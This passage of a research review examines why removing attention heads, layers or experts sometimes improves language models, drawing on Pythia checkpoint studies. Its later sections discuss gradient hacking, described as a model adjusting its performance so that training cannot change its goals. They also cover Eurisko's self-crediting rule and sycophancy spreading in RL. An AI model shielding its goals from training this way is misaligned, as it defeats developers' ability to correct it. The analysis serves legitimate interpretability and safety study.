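Llama 2's gain of almost 16 points on 1,066 reviews is far too large to be chance. The Mistral results suggest a reason for such jumps. In both Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, the model judges whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative, but the prompts are worded differently. Removing the same layer raised Mistral's score on one by ten points and lowered it on the other by eight. If the layer had made Mistral worse at judging reviews, removing it should have raised both scores. A change in how readily the model gives one of the two labels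 could produce both results.

Tropeano and colleagues also suspect that one-token answers are especially sensitive to the disturbance caused by removing layers. When they removed 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers, the only statistically significant gains were on sentiment tests, which made up three of the eight tests. The two Qwen3 models, which started with much higher sentiment scores than most of the other models, gained very little.

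Removing layers of neurons is much more damaging than removing attention layers. In earlier work that Tropeano and colleagues cite, removing eight attention layers lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight layers of neurons lowered it to 53.4%.

Many recent models divide the neurons of each layer into dozens or hundreds of groups called experts. For each token, a small router selects a few experts and adds up their weighted outputs. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) dropped roughly the lowest-weighted third of the selected experts and scaled up the weights of the others. Nine models kept 98.8% of their performance on average. The score stayed level or improved in six of 27 combinations of model and task type.

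Two of the four models examined in most detail improved their average score over 11 tests. Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 72.75 to 73.16 with six experts per token instead of ten, and GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.94 to 67.75 with three instead of four. The other two lost 1.5 and 2.1 points. Gains this small are weak evidence that any expert is harmful. Each model also keeps all its experts, and one skipped for one token could carry the most weight for the next. Both models that improved gained mainly in mathematics and programming, while their scores on short knowledge questions fell slightly. That again looks more like a trade-off between tasks than the removal of an overfitted component.

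### Models that see most of their text once

Overfitting depends on repetition. When a language model goes through its training text only once, every batch is new to it, so the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the loss on the whole training distribution. If a neuron lowers the loss on one past passage but raises it on new text, later batches will reduce its weights.

Nanda and colleagues saw the difference in a small transformer that learned to add five-digit numbers. When they trained it on fresh random pairs at every step, drawn from about ten billion possible pairs, its training and test losses matched throughout. When they restricted it to 700 examples, the two losses diverged widely.

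Models can still memorise text in a single pass. Large text collections contain many copies of some passages, and the three models in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* could reproduce training text word for word. Models may also memorise text on rare subjects. In the film-review example, it took 99 correctly labelled neighbours to make the harmful neuron useless, and some subjects appear in only a handful of documents. This harm should be confined to text that resembles the memorised passage, so removing it is unlikely to explain a 13-point gain in arithmetic.

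The evidence is against overfitting during pretraining as an explanation for broad gains. If a part were overfitted, deleting it should lower the loss on general text that the model had not trained on. L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, and the weak terms in GPT-J both hurt performance on narrow tests, but deleting either one raised that loss.

Overfitting is more likely in later stages of training, when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on a much smaller set of examples, often going through them several times. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, two of the models whose benchmark scores rose when Nguyen and colleagues removed a few heads, are assistants of this kind. To check for overfitting, one could remove the same heads and measure the loss on the examples from that later stage and on new examples written in the same way. If overfitting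 is the cause, the loss should rise on the training examples and fall on the new ones.

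## Parts that are harmful only partway through training

If a part is harmful only because training stopped too soon, further training should reduce the harm or make the part useful. Under the other explanations, a compromise between two tasks remains a compromise however long training lasts, a connection that training can't adjust separately stays harmful, and a part that has memorised its training examples may get worse with more passes through them.

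Researchers can test this prediction because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training. Each Pythia model has 154 of them, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion.

### A period in which the wrong name wins

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the Mary-and-John task through these checkpoints, counting a prompt as correct if the right name had a higher logit than the repeated one. Accuracy started near 50%, which is chance level. In the 160-million-weight model, it then fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, before rising to nearly 100%. The 410-million-weight model fell to 29.3% at the same step, and the 1-billion-weight model to 36.3% at step 1,000.

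General language modelling kept improving. On a fixed sample of the Pile, the smallest model's loss fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

At the low point, this model gave the wrong name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. Its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of the prompts. The model therefore wouldn't usually have written the wrong name, but it consistently ranked that name above the right one.

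### Replacing the heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin first replaced the output of each attention head separately to find the heads responsible for the wrong order. They kept a head on their list if replacing its output raised both the right name's probability and its lead over two other names, the repeated name and an unrelated third name. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then finalized the list.

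Next they averaged each listed head's output over prompts in which no name was repeated. On new prompts with different names and sentence templates, they replaced the heads' outputs with these averages at the last position, where the model predicts the next word. An output from a single prompt could have improved the score just by promoting the name in that prompt. Averaging over many names largely avoids this.

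The replacement raised the logit difference in all three models and in a fourth with the same design as the smallest but trained separately.

| Model | Step with lowest accuracy | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, separate run | 2,850 | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | 0.004 to 0.362 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
| 410M | 2,000 | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
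| 1B | 1,000 | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | 0.165 to 0.640 |

The first result is weak because its interval barely excludes zero, and all four intervals rest on only three or four sentence templates. Dahiya and Blondin also compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of other heads that attended to the names and affected the output in similar ways. In the released 160M model, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.09 on these prompts, while replacing any other set raised it by at most 0.06. In the separate run, replacing the best of the other sets raised it by 0.316, almost as much as the 0.319 from replacing the chosen heads.

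A further experiment showed that the heads copy names. The researchers changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, substituting what they would have read if a different name had been there. In the released 160M model, the original name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. Repetition itself added no extra boost, since two mentions of a name raised its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects.

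### The suppressing head develops later

Dahiya and Blondin searched the finished models for the single head that, when replaced by its own average, most reduced the logit difference. In the 160M model this was L8H9, which attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Replacing it cut the final logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

They then examined the same head at earlier points in training. At step 2,000, only 0.9% of its attention went to the second mention, and it had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. By step 3,000, 85% of its attention went to that mention, it noticeably lowered the logit, and accuracy was recovering.

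To test whether this head's later learning would have helped the early model, they copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and changed no other weights. They did the same at the other two model sizes.

| Model | Early logit difference | After the transplant | End of training | Share of the improvement recovered | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% | 68.7% |
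| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% | 81.0% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together recovered at most 11%, so the benefit doesn't come from mature weights in general. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the head still had to learn where to attend and what to write, not just produce a stronger output.

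*Talking Heads* (2024) reports that strengthening part of one head in early checkpoints of Pythia-160M similarly improved inhibition, which training had not yet fully developed. In inhibition, one head steers a later copying head away from the repeated name.

### How the same copying can change from harmful to useful

To see why the missing head matters so much, suppose the copying heads raise the repeated name's logit by 3 and the right name's by 2. Removing them improves the logit difference from −1 to 0.

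Later in training, a suppressing head learns to lower the repeated name's score by 4 when the model is predicting that name. The difference is now 2 − 3 + 4 = 3. Removing the copying heads at this stage leaves neither name with any support and the suppressing head with nothing to suppress, so the difference drops from 3 to 0. The copying heads' output is the same as it was earlier in training, and only the rest of the network has changed.

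Dahiya and Blondin found a reversal of this kind at the second mention of the name. In layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, they replaced the residual stream at that position with the stream from a prompt that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length gave nearly identical results, +0.92 and −4.13, so the effect comes from losing the original information. The same random replacement helped at the first mention and hurt at the right name, both early and late in training.

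The experiment replaces everything at that position, so it can't show which piece of information matters. A natural reading is that the second mention initially adds to the copying and later gives the suppressing head something to attend to.

McDougall and colleagues' theory that negative heads form to correct crude copying implies that copying heads and negative heads should appear at about the same time. In the separate 160M run, the copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, and a group of 15 suppressing heads was reliably helpful from step 6,000. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that heads copying the right name appear in Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and that copy-suppressing heads appear over roughly the same period.

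This timing fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression helps Pythia models with the name task because it mostly makes the repeated name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 Small it mostly does this to the right name.

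### Other training runs and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found the same early fall in accuracy in all nine of the other 160M Pythia models they tested, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in every one, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. Replacing the second mention in the text with a different name improved the logit difference in all nine, by 1.08 on average. The researchers did not repeat the head replacements in these runs.

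Two independently trained GPT-2 models showed the same order. At step 1,500, replacing the output of the first layer's neurons with their output on a prompt without repetition raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the output of the head that would later do most of the suppressing had almost no effect. In OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, the second mention also went from harmful to useful, though the early effect was only 0.04.

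Other tasks gave mixed results. When a prompt gave the capitals of two countries and then asked again about the first, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 8.3% before reaching 91.7%. A test of subject-verb agreement showed no reversal.

### Whether the early heads were harmful overall

The loss fell by 0.59 nats between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but this doesn't show that the copying heads were useful on general text. The heads could have been adding 0.01 nats while improvements elsewhere in the model lowered the loss by more. Testing this would require comparing the model with and without the heads at the same point in training, by replacing them at step 2,000 and measuring the loss on the Pile. Dahiya and Blondin don't report that measurement.

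Their smallest experiment shows how copying could be useful overall while hurting performance on the name task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the symbols were all different and the answer was the last one. In the rest, the third symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. Accuracy on these rarer examples fell below chance in all ten runs. In nine of those runs, disrupting the repeated symbol helped at first and hurt later in training.

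In a version with 50 symbols and 95% ordinary examples, a model that gives every symbol equal probability has a loss of ln 50, or 3.91 nats, on both kinds of example. If it learns only to copy the last symbol, it does best by giving that symbol a probability of 95% and splitting the rest equally among the other 49.

| What the model has learned | Loss on ordinary examples | Loss on exceptions | Average loss |
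|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Copying only | 0.05 | 6.89 | 0.39 |

Copying reduces the average loss by 90%, even though it makes the exceptions much harder. Deleting the copying part would therefore improve performance on the exceptions but make it far worse overall.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) provides direct evidence that early copying helps with real text. It studied models trained briefly on natural language before their main training. After 10 million words of the main training, their perplexity was 45% lower (about 0.6 nats) than that of models starting from random weights. One circuit of induction heads and the components that feed them carried most of this advantage. Grafted into a randomly initialized model, the circuit supplied about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the full advantage was only 1%, because the other models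 had learned the same things from the data.

These are not the same heads as in Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, so some of the name-copying heads could still have raised the loss on the Pile. But copying as a whole was probably one of the most useful things the early models had learned.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows why it is worth measuring both test scores and language-modelling loss. As a comparison for other removals, the paper reports the effect of zeroing four first-layer heads in a small trained model. This raised the model's score on an unfamiliar version of a test from 0.221 to 0.340 but worsened its language-modelling loss from 1.706 to 1.802 nats.

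### How the importance of heads changes during training

Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment throughout the training of a small German-to-English translation model. After the first one or two passes through the data, the translation score fell steadily as they removed more heads, whichever heads they removed first. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score. Training had made the score depend more on some heads and less on others, so many removals became less damaging. These results don't show whether any removals became beneficial.

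Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, disabled attention heads at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M and at 20 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. To disable a head, they set to zero the weights that determine where it attends and left the rest of the head in place. They studied how well differences between the models' representations of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", matched people's judgments of meaning.

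In the smaller model, disabling one head in layer 3 did more damage early in training, and disabling its neighbour did more damage later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". In the larger model, Pythia-410M, the effects were about 30 times smaller, and by the final layers they were mostly indistinguishable from those of disabling comparison heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, so other heads may do overlapping work. The researchers chose heads that seemed to help, so their results provide little evidence about harmful ones.

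Similar turnover occurs in other tasks. Tigges and colleagues found that one head in Pythia-160M began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed stable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1B, a head in layer 13 replaces one in layer 15 as the main head for matching verbs to subjects.

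In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared the induction heads present early in training with those present at the end, in three models of about a billion active weights. Only about a third of the heads identified at either point were identified at both. The sets are small, with three or four heads at the end, and in OLMo-1B they differed only because more heads became induction heads. In the other two models, some strong early induction heads stopped showing the induction pattern. Some of these became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, and removing them no longer affected the copying task.

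A head that harms a task at one checkpoint may be useful, idle or doing something else at a later one, so there is no need to assume that training removes the head.

### Where the training of a large model stops

Developers usually decide in advance how much text a large model will train on. Pythia-1B trained on 300 billion tokens, while the version of OLMo-1B that Xu studied trained on about 3 trillion. One of that OLMo model's three final induction heads met Xu's criterion only at the last checkpoint examined. It did not meet the criterion at the previous checkpoint, at 1.35 trillion tokens, so it would not have been counted if training had stopped at 300 billion.

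The weights nevertheless appear to settle. In *OPEN-1B*, once the attention weights stopped growing, the relative size of their updates depended mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the strength of weight decay. The planned schedule then reduced the learning rate, which shrank the updates. Weights can therefore stop moving while the gradient still points to an improvement. Defazio found that a simple correction to weight decay lowered the loss throughout training, so the usual settings had not reached the best loss available with the same data.

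### Whether beneficial ablations become rarer

No published study appears to have counted beneficial ablations at successive checkpoints of a large language model. The closest evidence comes from Dahiya and Blondin, who repeated their replacement of the same copying heads later in training. The benefit was much smaller and no longer consistently positive. In the released 160M model, the heads eventually became useful on a related test.

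The unfinished-training explanation predicts this decline, but some decline was likely anyway because the researchers picked those heads for being harmful at the model's worst checkpoint. Their list also leaves out any heads that became harmful later. A fair count would test every head at each checkpoint. For Pythia-160M, zeroing each of the 144 heads at all 154 checkpoints takes 22,176 evaluations, which is manageable for such a small model.

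Longer training seems to make networks more sensitive to disturbance. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added random changes of a fixed size to models' weights and found that the damage grew steadily with the number of training tokens. In a small transformer studied in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), zeroing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats before the model learned its task. Afterwards, zeroing a first-layer head raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. Both results suggest that a randomly chosen removal becomes less likely to help as training continues, though neither study looked for removals that still do.

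More training also doesn't guarantee that the missing counterpart will develop. Dahiya and Blondin trained two small GPT-2-style models on ordinary web text, one for 200,000 steps and the other for 105,000. Disrupting the second mention of the name improved the logit difference at 64 of the first model's 65 checkpoints and at all 46 of the second's. Neither model developed a strong preference for the right name. It is unknown whether they needed more training, more layers or different data.

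Unfinished training can't explain every beneficial ablation, because Nguyen and colleagues proved that one can remain in their two-task model even at the lowest possible joint loss.

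## Whether any such part persists at the network's expense

Some genes spread through a population even though they lower the fertility of the organisms that carry them, because they affect which genes parents pass on. Biologists call these genes selfish elements, without implying that they have intentions. A few writers on AI safety have asked whether part of a neural network could persist in a similar way, and a part whose removal improves the network is a natural candidate.

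### Meiotic drive

An organism with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half of its offspring, but a meiotic driver gets into more than half. *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* (Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez et al., 2017) traces one case to a single gene in fission yeast, wtf4. The gene produces a poison that reaches every spore (the yeast's equivalent of eggs and sperm) and an antidote concentrated in the spores that inherit the gene. Spores without the gene die. In one cross, 87% of the surviving spores inherited a marker close to wtf4 on the carrier's chromosome. The gene's own share may have been higher, because chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces, which can separate a gene from its marker.

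The poison raises the driver's share of the spores by killing those that lack it, without increasing the number that carry it. Suppose that 10% of the copies of the gene in a randomly mating population are drivers, and that the poison kills every unprotected spore. Parents with one copy of each version make up 18% of the population (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Half of their spores die, so the population loses 9% of its spores. The driver's share rises from 10% to 0.10/0.91, or about 11%, in one generation.

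For comparison, a group of linked genes in mice called the t haplotype disables rival sperm but has no such effect on eggs. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that 89.7% of 175 offspring inherited it from carrier fathers, while 51.8% of 203 inherited it from carrier mothers. The haplotype gains an advantage only in males, where it can disable rival sperm.

### Three conditions for a selfish part

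A selfish part of a network would have to meet three conditions, each with a counterpart in the yeast:

1. Harm: removing the part lowers the training loss, just as losing wtf4 would save spores.
2. Persistence: the part survives continued training and goes on doing harm, just as wtf4 survives from one generation to the next.
3. Self-maintenance: the part survives because of its own effect on the updates it receives, just as wtf4 survives because it kills spores that lack it.

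Harm should be measured by the loss alone, without the weight-decay penalty. With the values used earlier (k = 0.0001 and squared weights that sum to 100), a part's penalty is 0.005 nats. If the part lowers the loss by 0.003 nats, deleting it improves the combined objective by 0.002 nats but makes the network's predictions worse. Including the penalty would therefore count many slightly useful parts as harmful.

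A component's ability to maintain itself matters little unless the component also harms the network. In normal training, a useful attention head also survives through its effect on its own updates, because weakening it would raise the loss and the gradient would then restore it.

An ablation that improves performance can show that a part is harmful, provided the researcher measures the loss on the training data, but it cannot show whether the part will persist. The result depends on the network's current weights and the data used for the test. Persistence also depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the batches still to come. Two networks with identical weights would give the same ablation result even if one later lost the part during another trillion tokens of training and the other kept it because training had stopped.

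### Which explanations meet the conditions

| Explanation | Harm | Persistence | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between tasks | No, the joint loss rises | Yes | Only by being useful overall |
| Suppression (L10H7) | No, the loss on general text rises | Probably | Only by being useful overall |
| Interference weights | Yes, for some connections | Yes, if features must share weights | No, useful connections keep them in place |
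| Overfitting | Not on the training examples | Yes, while the examples repeat | Only by fitting the examples |
| Unfinished training | Possible at one checkpoint | No | No |
| Hump in the loss | Yes | Yes, unless an update carries the part over | Needs separate evidence |

The theorem about task conflict does involve a kind of competition between heads. Nguyen and colleagues call the head that ends up carrying a feature the "winning head". Its faster growth removes the error that would have made the other heads grow. This resembles a driver that eliminates its rivals, but it does the network almost no harm, because the combined coefficient ends up the same whichever head wins.

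Suppression is less settled than its row in the table suggests. Unlike L10H7, Wang's cancellers have not been tested on general text, so they could still meet the harm condition.

Interference weights come closer to persisting at the network's expense, because some of them raise the training loss. But those that remain after full training do so because useful connections depend on the same weights. Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits beside a useful one.

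Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied hitchhiking in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. They gave each output a score s for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. If ω is an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before, the average level T of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

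where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is the main term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A second term covers changes in the score of a given output, and is zero when the score depends only on the text.

In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers per prompt, the researchers rewarded a hidden quality but never the trait itself. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. They also trained a language model with half a billion weights on arithmetic questions that included a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how often wrong hints swayed the model.

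The covariance is positive for both drivers and hitchhikers, so its sign doesn't distinguish them. It also describes traits of outputs, not parts of a network. But it shows how a trait can spread in training without contributing to its own success.

A part behind a loss barrier meets the first two conditions: removing it lowers the loss, and if a small update weakens it, later updates restore it. It is selfish only if it also meets the self-maintenance condition, which requires that it helped create or preserve the barrier. The barrier may instead have arisen from the way later layers developed, with no contribution from the part.

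### Circuits that training doesn't rewrite

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which a model, or part of one, influences its own training updates to preserve itself. An evolutionary biologist, writing on an online forum, distinguishes two forms. In the first, which the biologist compares to cancer, a model with its own goals realises that training could change them and adjusts its performance to prevent this. In the second, some circuits last without any planning by the model because training fails to rewrite them, and they may become steadily harder to rewrite.

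The biologist compares this second form with meiotic drive. This form should be most common where gradients don't reach a part, or where disturbing the part would raise the loss. Disturbing any useful part of a network would also raise the loss, so that condition supports the comparison only if there is a hump, where disturbing the part raises the loss but removing it completely would help.

The biologist also points to a safeguard that gradient descent lacks. Chromosomes exchange pieces when an organism makes eggs or sperm, so a gene keeps acquiring new neighbours. A gene that needs particular partners to spread at the organism's expense will often lose them, and the most reliable way for it to spread is to help build a healthy organism. One reply was that dropout has a partly similar effect. It would disrupt a harmful circuit that needed several units at once, but could also favour harmful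 circuits with spare copies.

One component of an older program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, did maintain itself. In the early 1980s, Eurisko generated rules of thumb and gave each a numerical worth, based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. One new rule reached 999, nearly the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually moved some of the code to a protected level that the rules couldn't modify.

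Eurisko's rule could write directly to the record that determined whether it was kept. An attention head has no such access, because the training software computes the gradient outside the network. A head can affect its updates only through its effect on the network's outputs and on the parts connected to it.

A simulation posted on a forum suggests that this indirect route could be enough in principle. Its loss sloped steadily downhill along one coordinate, and each of 16 other coordinates strengthened its own pattern of bumps as it grew. Noisy gradient descent moved downhill for about 2,500 steps. Then a group of patterns that tended to increase their own coordinates grew rapidly, and by about step 4,000 progress had stopped.

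The designer had built the feedback into the loss, and acknowledged that the simulation is weak evidence of how common such traps are in practice. A critic also suggested that the search had got stuck on the first ridge it reached, with no competition between patterns. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* describes an attempt to construct a gradient hacker by hand in a real model. The attempt produced neither a good example nor a proof that one is impossible.

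### Two copies that have to match

Part of the disagreement is about whether gradient descent works like natural selection. A widely discussed forum post argues that it doesn't, using the example of a network with two identical modules and another component that passes on their output if they agree and ruins it if they differ. A genetic algorithm makes random changes and keeps the versions that score best. It would almost never change both modules in the same way, so it would leave them unchanged, whereas gradient descent changes both at once.

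Here is a version with made-up numbers. Each module has one weight, a or b, both equal to 1, and the loss is

L = (a + b)/2 + 1,000 × (a − b)²

Lowering only a by 0.1 raises the loss by 9.95, so a genetic algorithm would reject the change. But when the weights are equal, the second term, the mismatch penalty, has zero slope, and the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is 0.5. Gradient descent therefore lowers both weights together, and the penalty never applies.

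One objection was that this works only in theory. In practice, rounding errors and noise push the two weights slightly apart, and the steep penalty then dominates the gradient. In this example, any gap between the weights grows unless the learning rate is below 0.0005. At 0.0004, each step lowers both weights by 0.0002, so lowering them by 0.1 takes 500 steps. The duplicate therefore slows training but doesn't stop it. Another participant replied that two modules shaped by noisy training would never match exactly, so the checking component would have to tolerate small differences or the network would always fail.

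The contrast with genetic algorithms also depends on the size of the changes. In the example, a random change that lowers only *a* improves the loss if it is smaller than 0.0005. More generally, Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, derived that when mutations are small, a genetic algorithm that keeps the best of one parent and its mutated copies follows the gradient on average, with added noise.

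A different proposal needs no checking component. Suppose a network classifies animals using two separate calculations, one for the number of legs and one for size. Each contains a harmful piece that can ruin the answer by itself on certain inputs. If m and n are the strengths of the two pieces, between 0 and 1, the extra loss might be

L = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − n)

At m = n = 1, deleting either piece alone changes nothing, but deleting both removes all the harm. The slope is 1 − n with respect to m and 1 − m with respect to n. Both are zero here, so gradient descent leaves both pieces unchanged.

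A critic answered that if neither weight has any effect alone, changing both can't have an effect either, but this is true only of the slope. If both strengths fall to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.99. The starting point is a saddle, and a small disturbance is enough to move the weights away from it. Once noise has lowered m to 0.9, the slope for n is 0.1, so gradient descent lowers n, which steepens the slope for m. Weight decay could start the same process. Such a pair could last a long time if the loss were very flat near full strength, but it wouldn't be stable.

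### One loss and no separate route of inheritance

The most general argument against selfish parts is that training adjusts every weight in a network to reduce the same loss. The yeast gene can spread because only some spores inherit it and it kills the rest. A network has one copy of each weight, and each training step carries every weight forward, so no part can leave more copies than another. If a circuit raises the loss, gradient descent adjusts its internal weights, its inputs, its outputs and whatever reads from it in the same step.

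*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as a kind of selection, since it strengthens some of the random patterns in the starting weights and weakens others. But this selection happens only once, and gradient descent has no mechanism like evolution's for continually generating new variants to select from.

This argument is convincing about shielding. A head that always attends to the same position may have almost no gradient on the weights that determine where it attends. Its output weights still receive a gradient, because changing them directly changes what the head adds to the residual stream. That gradient is zero only if the head's output, averaged over the training text, has no consistent relation to the error. A developer can block gradients from reaching a part, but the block is visible in the code.

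The argument is weaker if the loss has to rise before a harmful part can be removed. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the same loss, but this doesn't ensure that every harmful part can be removed through changes that steadily lower it.

Mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into experts, are a partial exception to the idea that all parts receive the same treatment. An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports that routers tended to settle on the same few experts. The favoured experts trained faster, so the router chose them even more. *Robust Experts* (2025) notes that some experts may receive no gradient if the router gives them too little probability at the start.

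This is the closest real case to self-maintenance. An expert's early advantage increases its own share of the training and reduces its rivals' share. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied how long such an imbalance lasts. For two experts, suppose the neglected one has a constant advantage of 1 in its gradient. Its probability x then grows at the rate

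dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²

The x² makes recovery very slow when x is small. The neglected expert takes about 54 units of time to reach 50% if it starts from 1%, and about 506 if it starts from 0.1%.

In the same work's simplified model, where the experts can also learn and all have the same target, every expert eventually settles at a probability above zero. So the imbalance can outlast a training run without being permanent. Favoured experts probably don't meet the harm condition either. Removing one would leave its tokens to experts with less training, which should raise the loss. The network is worse off only compared with one that had trained its experts more evenly. Developers try to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use, which has a similar role to the rules that give each version of a gene an equal chance of being passed on.

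Reinforcement learning could give such a part another way to persist, because the model generates the outputs it learns from. Suppose, for illustration, that a better answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each response, and training samples eight responses per question. The better answer then appears at least once for 7.7% of questions. If some part of the model cuts the chance per response to 0.1%, the better answer appears for only 0.8% of questions, so training has about a tenth as many chances to reinforce it and weaken the part. The part would therefore help maintain itself. This can't happen in ordinary pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model predicts.

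### Experiments that would tell the readings apart

Four measurements would separate most of the explanations for a part whose removal raises a test score.

| Measurement | Conflict between tasks | Unfinished training | Hump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss after removal | Rises | May fall | Falls |
| Training loss after slight weakening | Flat or slightly higher | Often falls | Flat or slightly higher |
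| The part after more training | Stays | Weakens or becomes useful | Stays |
| The part after removal and more training | Something equivalent returns | Harmful version stays away | Stays away |

The first test should be the loss on the training distribution, since most candidates may fail it. If removing a head changes the loss on individual tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a million tokens would give a standard error of about 0.0001 nats, or somewhat more because tokens from the same document are correlated. Researchers have measured this loss in a few cases. L10H7 and GPT-J's weak matrix terms failed the harm condition, while the token vectors in GPT-2 Small's residual stream and some of the virtual weights in Turner and co-workers' model met it. Nguyen's team reports only task accuracy for the heads in SmolLM3, Qwen and Llama, so those heads remain untested on training loss.

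For a head that passes, the next step is to compute the signed derivative of the loss with respect to its gate and average it over training text. A positive value means that weakening the head slightly would help. A value near or below zero, combined with a lower loss after full removal, suggests that the loss rises before it falls as the head is gradually weakened. Michel and colleagues calculated gate derivatives for attention heads but discarded their signs. None of the studies of beneficial head removal reports this combination of measurements.

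Published checkpoints make it easy to study the effect of continued training. Dahiya and Blondin compared early and final checkpoints, and the reversal they found at the second mention of the name also appears in larger models. In the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, replacing the residual stream at that position improved the logit difference by 0.84 and 0.43 early in training but lowered it by 4.12 and 3.96 at the end. Dahiya and Blondin also tested prompts about a war that began in 1723 and ended in "17…", where the model should choose an ending above 23. In all three models tested, replacing the stream at the digits of the starting year helped at step 1,000 and hurt at the end. These results are evidence against persistence, although they concern information at one position and not a particular head.

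Results from further training are harder to interpret in a finished model. Its learning rate has usually fallen almost to zero, so a part might survive only because the updates are tiny. Raising the learning rate makes the updates larger but disturbs the whole network, and a large enough step could move the part across a region of higher loss. Comparing several learning rates would help to separate the two effects.

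A researcher could test whether a part regrows by setting its output weights to zero, leaving its other weights unchanged and resuming training, while also training an unmodified copy of the network on the same batches. If all of the part's weights were set to zero, it could remain at zero even if it were useful, because the gradient on each weight depends on the others. If the part returns, something in the data or the rest of the network must have caused it to, since the part itself had no effect when training resumed. The pruning and retraining experiments described earlier don't show whether a part would regrow, because they kept the deleted weights at zero.

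Repeating the measurements across training runs would show whether a harmful part is an accident of the starting weights. The early fall in accuracy on the name task recurred in every Pythia run tested, so something in the data or the model's design probably causes it. The interference weights in Olah and colleagues' toy networks, by contrast, differed between the two copies. Nobody appears to have checked whether the heads whose removal improves benchmark scores recur across runs. Even if they did, that wouldn't show they were selfish, since a compromise between tasks should recur as well.

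These tests would still not distinguish a stranded part from a self-maintaining one. That requires changing the part's influence on training. A researcher could train two copies of the network on the same batches, starting from a checkpoint before the hump appeared. One would train normally. In the other, the later layers would compute their updates as if the part always produced its average output, so they couldn't adapt to what it does on each text. If the hump forms only in the first copy, the part's own output helped to create it. A third copy, with a different head's weights in the same place, would show whether the hump depends on what the part does or whether any head that was there early enough would have become just as hard to remove.
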